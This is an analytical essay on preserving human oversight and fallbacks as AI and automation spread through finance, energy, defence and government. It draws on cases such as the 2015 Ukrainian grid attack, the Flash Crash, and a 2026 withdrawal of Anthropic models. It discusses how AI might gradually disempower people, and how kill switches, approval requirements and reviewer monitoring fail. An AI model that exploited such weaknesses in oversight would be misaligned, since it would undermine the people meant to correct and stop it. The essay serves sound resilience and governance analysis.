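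An agency's spare software capacity after an outage matters as much as its manual capacity during one. If the software can handle only slightly more cases than arrive on a normal day, the backlog will clear very slowly, and if it can handle only the 20,000 that arrive each day, the backlog will never shrink.

How long people wait depends on the order in which the agency takes their cases. If it handles them in order of arrival, nobody waits more than about four days. If it handles each day's new cases first and uses the remaining capacity for old ones, the last people whose cases built up during the outage wait at least 20 days. Managers might be tempted to put new cases first because the daily figures then look normal again quickly. Neither order may be fast enough for someone who needs a payment to cover the rent, so staff would also have to pick out urgent cases.

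The damage can spread when other work has to wait for the missing step. Neely summarises a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who treat an economy as a chain of interdependent tasks. In this model, if automation makes tasks worth 1% of the economy ten times as productive, total output rises by less than 1%. If the productivity of those tasks instead falls to a tenth, output immediately falls by 68%.

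One standard formula that reproduces these figures is

*Y* = (0.99 + 0.01 × *x*⁻⁴)^(−1/4),

where *Y* is output and *x* is the productivity of the automated tasks, both relative to normal. Setting *x* to 10 gives 1.0025, a gain of a quarter of one per cent. Setting *x* to 0.1 gives about 0.32, the 68% fall. If a fallback keeps *x* at 0.5, output falls by only about 3%, so even a partial fallback can be very valuable.

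The size of the effect depends on assumptions about how badly the rest of the economy needs the missing tasks, as Neely acknowledges. With exponents of −1 in place of −4 and −1/4, which makes substitution easier, output would fall by about 8%. The model is more useful for studying a payment system, which other businesses cannot easily work around, than software that drafts marketing emails.

### Ukraine, 2015: power restored by hand

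On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off the electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. The main public accounts, both from 2016, are an article by Kim Zetter in Wired and a joint analysis by the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and the American power industry's centre for sharing security information.

After spending months inside the companies' networks, the attackers used the companies' own remote controls to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations. At one company, an operator who had been locked out watched the cursor move across the screen as the attackers opened breakers. The operators had lost authority over the system but could still work without it, which is almost the reverse of the benefits director's position.

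Crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual control and closed the breakers. Power returned within about six hours. Repairing the automated system took much longer, because the attackers had wiped computers and damaged the devices that pass commands to the substations. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to operate some substations by hand.

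This is strong evidence that a manual fallback can restore a critical service, though the conditions were fairly favourable. The crews had a limited number of substations to reach and could close the breakers on the spot. They only had to replace remote control, since people were already making the decisions. Zetter noted that many American power systems lack manual backups, so an attack on their automation could be harder to recover from. Public accounts also give few details about how many crews took part or what they had rehearsed, so another company could not easily use them to decide how many people to keep for manual operation.

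### Two AI models withdrawn overnight, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed that this justified a withdrawal, but the company complied. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that it disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

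The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

A customer whose contract guaranteed six months' notice would still have lost access that evening. An organisation's plan for its supplier going bankrupt or raising prices may therefore be far too slow for a government order, which can cut off access even if the supplier wants to keep serving the organisation.

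There is little public evidence of what users did. 华尔街见闻, citing the Financial Times, reports that the withdrawal noticeably slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June. But annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so customers evidently did not abandon its products in large numbers. Many could have gone back to older Claude models, which the order did not affect, but no published figures show how many did so, how many moved to a competitor and how many waited.

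The case is also a weak test of dependence because Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, three days before the order. Few organisations could have rebuilt their work around them by then. About two months after the release, Fable 5 still accounted for only around 11% of business spending on Anthropic's products, according to figures from the payments company Ramp reported by 华尔街见闻. Analysts and investors attributed this mainly to its price and to older models being good enough for most work.

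Mythos 5's users might have felt the loss more. Anthropic had given the model, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A security team that lost it halfway through checking its software would have known that some flaws might remain, but might not have known how to find them with a weaker model. None of these organisations appears to have published an account of those weeks.

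### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon chose to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It took more than seven months to do so.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| June | It is still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| End of August | Its original deadline for removing Anthropic's products passes |
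| 10 September | A senior official says that about 90% of the work has moved |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court upholds the blacklisting |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports the testing in June, and Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the court's decision. According to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting, the Pentagon missed its deadline because Claude was built into several systems. 정 puts the delay at about two months, but the end of August and the BBC's report are only five weeks apart.

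The Maven targeting system seems to have moved off Claude sooner. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters in September that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Still, the designation had not made the software any easier to remove, and Maven was reportedly running Claude when the United States went to war with Iran at the end of February.

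Michael also acknowledged that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon now uses several suppliers. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models were added to the general AI portal on 31 August. That portal is separate from the classified systems, so these additions do not show how far the Pentagon had got in replacing Claude.

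The official account of how well the change went is hard to check. Michael said it had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that Grok was much faster than both. He was defending a decision that Anthropic was challenging in court, and he gave no test results. He also did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or the amount of work, and the remaining 10% could have been a few forgotten tools or the most difficult systems.

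The Pentagon's experience suggests that even a customer with enormous resources and at least three willing suppliers may need months to replace a model. This is partly because a new model can respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to retest the software around it. But the Pentagon never had to do without AI altogether, because Maven kept running throughout. The cell of about 20 people that had matched the work of 2,000 in an exercise would still have needed a system like Maven.

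### Will going back become too costly?

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that organisations have limited time to prepare for problems with AI in American infrastructure. They warn that reversing course or fixing problems later will become difficult and "prohibitively costly". They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would increase reliance on it and leave people fewer chances to intervene. They therefore want governments and companies to make the technology more resilient while still building it into infrastructure.

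Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The comparison supports the idea that companies rarely undo such a change, even when it brings new dangers. Utilities have had to keep paying for security, but they have not permanently lost control of their services. The Ukrainian crews showed that a company can use remote control every day and still manage without it for a while.

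Whether an organisation can afford to stop using a system probably depends on what it would use instead. Changing suppliers may get easier if several companies offer similar models. Going back to manual work gets harder as experienced staff leave, because someone has to teach their replacements. Hiring from other companies may not help if they have also stopped doing the work by hand.

Another difficulty, according to the study, is that AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator might, for example, rely on AI in a distant data centre to plan how to restore power after a blackout. The data centre may have backup power for a day or two, but the telephone masts between it and the operator may have less. The operator could then have to restore power to the masts before it could use the software. A printed plan and crews who have practised it would avoid this problem.

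Pendleton and colleagues write that AI is becoming essential to managing the American grid. But according to the available evidence, power companies use AI mainly for forecasting and maintenance, and relatively little for direct control. If that is right, the energy sector still has time to keep its manual alternatives, and doing so now would be fairly cheap.

### Competition and the point of no return

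*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives a reason why organisations might not use that time. Its argument is about whole societies and does not require a sudden disaster or an AI system that seeks power.

1. Companies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more of these roles.
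3. Organisations that keep people in the roles fall behind competitors that do not, so even reluctant ones delegate more.
4. As organisations need people less, people have less power to influence them. A strike, for example, achieves little if the software keeps working.
5. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in others. Companies that have grown rich from AI can lobby against rules that would slow it down.

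Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people with so little influence that they could not reverse it.

A bank deciding whether to keep a manual fallback is an example of the third step. Suppose the fallback costs £5 million a year and the bank's system fails badly once every 20 years. Without a fallback, each failure costs the bank £60 million and everyone else £140 million. The bank's average loss is then £3 million a year, so it saves £2 million a year by getting rid of the fallback. Society as a whole, including the bank, loses an average of £10 million a year, which is twice the cost of the fallback. This can happen without anyone at the bank being careless, and a bank that keeps its fallback has higher costs than competitors that don't.

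The later steps are more doubtful, because people can keep their influence without being needed as workers, as pensioners do in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work and taxes, so the example does not show what would happen if states needed hardly anyone, and nobody can test that yet.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. By this standard, the benefits director has kept the right to decide but has no ready replacement for the system. If the agency could hire and train more caseworkers within a year, its dependence would be serious but not permanent.

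In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to arrive more slowly than its capabilities, arguing that the pace will depend more on how people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can easily check and on open-ended ones. A bank may therefore automate payment matching long before it automates its response to a panic among its customers.

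Applied to the four sectors, these arguments suggest different things to look for.

| Sector | If competition drives delegation | If organisations set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Firms let agents trade and pay as soon as one rival profits from it, then close the desks that could take over | Firms keep human approval for sensitive tasks for years while they work out liability and testing |
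| Energy | Companies cut forecasting and control-room staff to lower costs, though local monopolies face less pressure | Long-lived equipment and reliability rules keep most AI in advisory roles |
| Defence | Fear of a faster enemy shortens human review, even in peacetime | Purchasing, training and doctrine slow adoption, and units keep older methods |
| Government | Tight budgets take the place of competition, and agencies lose the staff who could decide cases | Old computer systems, law and public opposition make adoption slow and uneven |

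The evidence so far is mixed. British financial firms' caution about giving agents broad autonomy fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues. Maven fits both views, since it took about nine years to become a permanent programme but gained users very quickly towards the end. Delegating too much can also put a company at a competitive disadvantage, as Klarna discovered when its service got worse. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition discourages excessive delegation only while people handle unusual cases better than AI, so it may not prevent later rounds of delegation.

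The two arguments also conflict less than they seem to, because Kapoor and colleagues' claim is mainly about speed. Slow adoption gives an organisation time to build a fallback, but experienced staff can retire in that time without anyone noticing what the organisation has lost. Kapoor and colleagues themselves consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

How an organisation responds to a failure may be the best early sign of whether it is becoming more or less dependent on automation. Klarna promised to hire people again. The Pentagon responded to its dependence on one AI model by buying several, which protects it against losing a supplier but does not bring back the staff who once did the work by hand.

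## Which safeguards keep human intervention possible?

Most safeguards protect only one or two steps of an intervention, so an organisation usually needs several. The Pentagon's extra suppliers, for example, protect it if one AI model becomes unavailable, but they would not help an officer notice that a target record is years out of date.

| Safeguard | Steps it mainly protects | How it tends to fail |
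|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits and pauses | Acting, and time for the other steps | The limit measures the wrong thing, or the stop does harm of its own |
| Required human approval | Deciding | The person approves nearly everything |
| Screens that make reviewers think first | Noticing and diagnosing | Reviewers dislike them, and they slow the work |
| Limits on what a system may do alone | Acting and restoring | Many small permitted actions add up to a large one |
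| Planted errors | Noticing | They cover only the errors someone thought of |
| Practice and a fallback | Acting and restoring | Staff leave, or nobody rehearses a busy day |

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Markets were already falling that afternoon when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

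This rule made the program speed up when it should have slowed down. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If short-term traders' software then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, the program would try to sell 4,500, even though no lasting buyers had arrived. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an account of the official findings in the trade publication FOW, reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 in total, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000.

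At 2:45:28 the exchange, CME, automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Its software does this when waiting orders would set off a chain of sales at falling prices. IFM, an education organisation for the futures industry, explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. The pause began exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. Afterwards selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

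Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose anything, so the pause probably helped by breaking the loop between the programs and letting buyers' orders build up. The price may also have already fallen far enough to attract buyers. But the pause likely contributed to the recovery, given its timing and the fact that the large seller was still active when prices recovered.

The pause did not protect individual shares. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, found that many market makers' own software had stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation. With so many market makers paused at once, few serious offers to buy remained. Some shares traded for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

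An official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. But the committee warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, and urged exchanges to examine their pre-trade checks on orders.

### Limits, circuit breakers and kill switches

| | Pre-trade limit | Circuit breaker | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
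| What it stops | An order, or any order that would take a firm past its limit | Trading in one product or a whole market | A program, or all of a firm's trading |
| What triggers it | A fixed limit on price, size or total exposure | A price move past a fixed threshold | Usually a person's decision |
| When it acts | Before the order reaches the market | After prices have moved | After someone has noticed and decided |

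A pre-trade limit is the fastest of these safeguards because it can prevent the first bad trade. It works only if it measures the right quantity and is connected to something that can stop trading. Knight Capital had one limit that measured the wrong quantity and another that wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading.

Circuit breakers act later but cover every firm in the market. Before 3:25 p.m., falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 each halt American share trading for 15 minutes, according to JD Supra, a legal website. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010 the index was down more than 8% at its lowest, which would trigger a halt today but did not under the rules of the time. The exchanges used the newer halts on 9 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Futures have narrower limits outside American trading hours. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a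 two-minute pause if the S&P 500 contract moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

A 15-minute trading halt gives people enough time to read the news, check their systems and raise money to buy. But a badly chosen threshold can cause the fall it is meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close that investors had reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before trading ended for the day. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

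A kill switch stops all trading by a program or a firm and usually cancels its waiting orders. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. The switch is useful when something goes wrong that no limit was designed to catch, but it works only as fast as people react. Switching off an automated system may also leave people with a job they cannot do by hand. In March 2019, faulty software was pushing down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, and the pilots cut the power to the motor it was using. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct its trim with the hand wheel. The power came back on, the software pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed.

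### When stopping does harm

The Bank of England discusses safeguards for human intervention with a group of experts from banks, technology companies and universities. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members asked whether a kill switch could shut down a faulty system and block payments across the financial system at the same time. Members also discussed how AI agents might act too quickly for kill switches or the usual referral of problems to senior staff to work. Participants in one of the group's workshops suggested predefined circuit breakers for some high-risk uses. The views recorded in the minutes are those of members and do not represent Bank policy.

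On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre stopped trading on CME for about ten hours, which gives some idea of the harm a halt can cause. Holders of futures could not sell them there or use them to offset other risks. A market participant quoted by Fortune (2025) worried about clients who trade after hours and about investors' confidence. The failure came on a quiet day after an American holiday and could have done far more damage during a panic. A planned 15-minute pause is much less disruptive because everyone knows when it will end.

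As at the benefits agency, the cost of stopping determines how sure managers must be before they act. Suppose a fault in a bank's payment agent would do £10 million of harm an hour. A switch that stops all the bank's payments costs £4 million an hour, so it is worth using only once the chance of a fault reaches 40%. A switch that stops only the agent's payments to new recipients costs £200,000 an hour, so a 2% chance is enough. Managers can therefore use narrow switches on weaker evidence, as long as the fault stays within the part the switch can stop.

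In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown" (Breeden, 2026). Such safeguards would address a gap in present controls, since the supervisor of one fund's agent cannot see or stop other funds' agents. Breeden also discussed the problem of keeping services going.

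A circuit breaker meant to stop faulty AI trading agents would be harder to design than an ordinary one, which only has to measure prices. Someone would have to establish within minutes that the agents are wrong, rather than reacting correctly to terrible news. Stopping only the agents may also remove some of the buyers, as the market makers' pauses did in 2010. A stop based on price requires no such judgment, but it halts trading for everyone.

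Breeden also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Her example was "Power Banking", which Ukraine launched in 2022 to keep a shared network of bank branches working through blackouts. She also asked about completely separate backup systems and the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from bare hardware. She did not propose rules for any of these options.

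Having one bank take over another's payments would help restore service after a failure, but only within limits. Suppose two banks each handle 5 million payments a day and have the capacity for 6 million. If one fails, the other can take on only 1 million of its daily payments, so the banks would have to agree in advance which ones come first, such as wages and card purchases. The second bank would also need an up-to-date record of the first one's balances. The arrangement would help little if both banks failed because they used the same cloud provider.

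### What the EU's AI Act requires

Automatic stops give people time, but someone still has to decide well. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
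- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Organisations that use such systems must also give the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The measures can include built-in limits that the system cannot override. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, and *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, points out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation either.

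High-risk systems include safety components in the electricity supply, software that scores people's creditworthiness, and software that helps decide who gets public benefits. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Its credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud, and trading programs are not on the high-risk list. Article 14 therefore covers only some of the systems on which critical sectors depend.

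It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Several of the listed abilities are hard to guarantee by design. A company cannot build in an overseer's awareness of automation bias the way it can install and test a stop button. In Skitka's experiment, even students who had learned about the bias missed as many unannounced events as the others.

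### Ben Green's objection

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, published a review of 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make matters worse, because they "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*).

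Suppose an agency wants to use a fraud model that is often wrong. Critics object, so the agency promises that an official will review every case, and the objections become much weaker. The official, who has four minutes per case and the same data the model used, agrees with nearly all of its results. When a wrong accusation comes to light, the agency can blame the official, so the review mainly protects the agency.

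Green wanted institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review both before the agency could use the algorithm. Robodebt would probably have failed this test, since the government's own lawyers had advised that averaging incomes did not comply with the law.

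Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the form of oversight to the level of risk, and giving overseers rigorous training and the authority to challenge the system. These measures would help where review is weak or powerless, but they don't answer Green's main claim that people often can't do the job of oversight even when they have the authority.

The experimental evidence is less bleak than Green's conclusion. When a language model contradicted dermatologists' correct answers with wrong ones, the dermatologists kept their answers in about two-thirds of cases. Airport screeners found most smuggled items in covert tests. People can therefore catch many errors under suitable conditions, though rarely all of them.

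Institutional review takes place mostly before launch and judges the system as a whole, so reviewers cannot see that one claimant's payslips contradict the record. A person wrongly accused of fraud needs an official who can look at the evidence and cancel the decision. The legal scholar Johann Laux combines the two approaches, arguing that oversight under the AI Act should include checks on the overseers themselves because they may be incompetent or biased.

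These replies do not refute Green's most useful point, which is that an organisation should have to show that human review works before relying on it. It could do so by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

### When oversight is real

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, explains in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) what human review requires beyond a signature. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

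Overseers need enough time to react and a screen that helps them do so. They also need the authority to overrule the system, without fear of the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. The EDPS illustrates the lack of authority with British school exams in 2020. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The government abandoned the adjusted grades within days of publishing the A-level results, after public protests.

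The system should also detect cases it cannot handle, stop, and pass them to a person. The EDPS gives the example of benefits software that finds a conflict between someone's income records and their declared income. Robodebt's software responded to this kind of conflict with a debt notice. Passing these cases to a person would have been much fairer, but the agency would have needed far more staff. The EDPS also warns against assuming that software will detect the cases it cannot handle, since it may encounter situations its designers did not foresee.

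Another recommendation is to show a confidence score and a clear rationale with each output. This helps only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of outputs scored at 90% are right. A reviewer who sees a high score next to a wrong answer is worse off than one who sees no score, as with the citations in the dermatology trial.

Finally, the EDPS recommends that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. This is a sensible default because it prevents organisations from avoiding safeguards by calling their software advisory.

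### Screens that make reviewers think first

An interface can encourage independent judgement by changing when and how the system's advice appears. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. An AI system suggested answers, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation or a note about the AI's uncertainty. Others used one of three designs meant to interrupt quick agreement:

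- They had to choose an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change it.
- They had to wait before the suggestion appeared.
- They saw the suggestion only if they asked for it.

Taken together, these three designs significantly reduced the tendency to accept wrong suggestions, compared with the designs that showed an explanation or uncertainty immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least useful to the reviewers who need them most. The participants were members of the public doing a task with no serious consequences.

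In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested a similar idea with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording their findings first did not make them slower.

Designs that add information, such as the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues showed to doctors, may therefore work better than those that only add effort. A bank could combine the two ideas. If analysts recorded their own view of 500 payments a day and agreed with the software on 450, a second analyst or an independent system would need to examine only the 50 disagreements. This would not catch errors that the analysts and the software share, and it would take more staff. If an independent judgement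 takes three minutes and a quick check takes one, the first analysts would need 25 hours a day in total instead of about eight. The method is easiest to justify for decisions where an error would do serious harm.

### Matching autonomy to the damage an error can do

Careful review takes substantial resources, so an organisation has to choose which actions to review this way. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements for critical infrastructure and suggest where each fits.

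| Arrangement | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing routinely; the system has safety limits and a fallback | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| On the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Predicting which machines need maintenance |
| In the loop | Approve each action first | Reconnecting and restoring a service |
| In command | Set goals, limits and rules for involving senior staff | Large failures and crises |

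The choice of arrangement depends on the consequences of an error, the time available, the complexity of the task and the operator's mental load. One organisation can use several arrangements at once, or switch between them. Weighing all these factors is better than ranking tasks by risk alone, as Kandikatla and Radeljić largely do when they reserve on-the-loop supervision for low-risk systems. A spreading power failure is very risky, but requiring human approval in the seconds before Spain lost its link to Europe would have prevented any timely response.

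Sharma and Pursiainen argue their case without testing it, and its weak point is the switch to human command in a crisis, when, they acknowledge, stress and too much information worsen people's judgement. Operators would be taking over in the hardest conditions, as Bainbridge warned, so the arrangement relies on the simulation and exercises that the paper also recommends.

Reversibility deserves more weight than it gets in their scheme. Combining it with the time available gives a simple rule for most actions.

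| | The action is easy to undo | The action is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has time to review it | Let the system act and check a sample afterwards, as when it sorts applications by type | Require approval, as when it would cancel a family's benefit |
| Nobody has time to review it | Let the system act within fixed limits, as when it holds a suspicious card payment | Delegate only if the automatic response is proven and reliable, as Patriot's was not in 2003 |

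A rule like this can make approval manageable again. An agent that takes 30 actions a minute overwhelms a reviewer who can check two a minute. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. If only that share needed approval, the reviewer would get about one request every four minutes and could read each one properly. The rule's weakness is that the organisation must identify the irreversible actions in advance, and a series of small, reversible actions can have an irreversible result.

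A spending limit on an AI agent can still allow large losses if it applies only to individual purchases. In November 2026 the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that separate guidance tells consumers they could approve each transaction or let an agent act within preset limits. If a customer sets only a limit of £50 per purchase, an agent that makes 100 mistaken purchases can spend £5,000. Adding a limit of £200 a month would cap the loss without requiring the customer to approve each purchase.

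The FCA mostly applies existing rules to firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the system. Firms should also work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions.

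The reference to stress is valuable because a control that works on an ordinary day may be too slow in a panic. But the expectations, as Albu and Business Quarter describe them, do not set a maximum time for stopping an agent or specify which transactions always need a person's approval. This lets firms choose controls that suit their products, but two banks could give similar agents very different amounts of freedom and both believe they had complied. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a person in the loop for every action an agent takes, so it matters a great deal which actions still require one.

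Firms that match an agent's autonomy to their own risks may still miss the danger to everyone else. A fund can reasonably classify the sale of a few bonds as small and easy to reverse, even if a thousand other funds' agents are about to make the same sale. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance, says more generally that as firms and consumers delegate more, the risk shifts from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. According to the law firm TLT, the review expects people to move from doing tasks towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes. Someone would then have to set boundaries for the market as well as for each firm.

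In a statement on 30 November 2026 titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

The call leaves "control" undefined. If control means approving each action, a relay that disconnects a faulty power line already breaks the principle. If it means choosing the settings beforehand, a bank could comply while its agents made millions of payments that nobody saw. A workable agreement would have to specify who must be able to stop which systems, how quickly, and how they would prove that they can.
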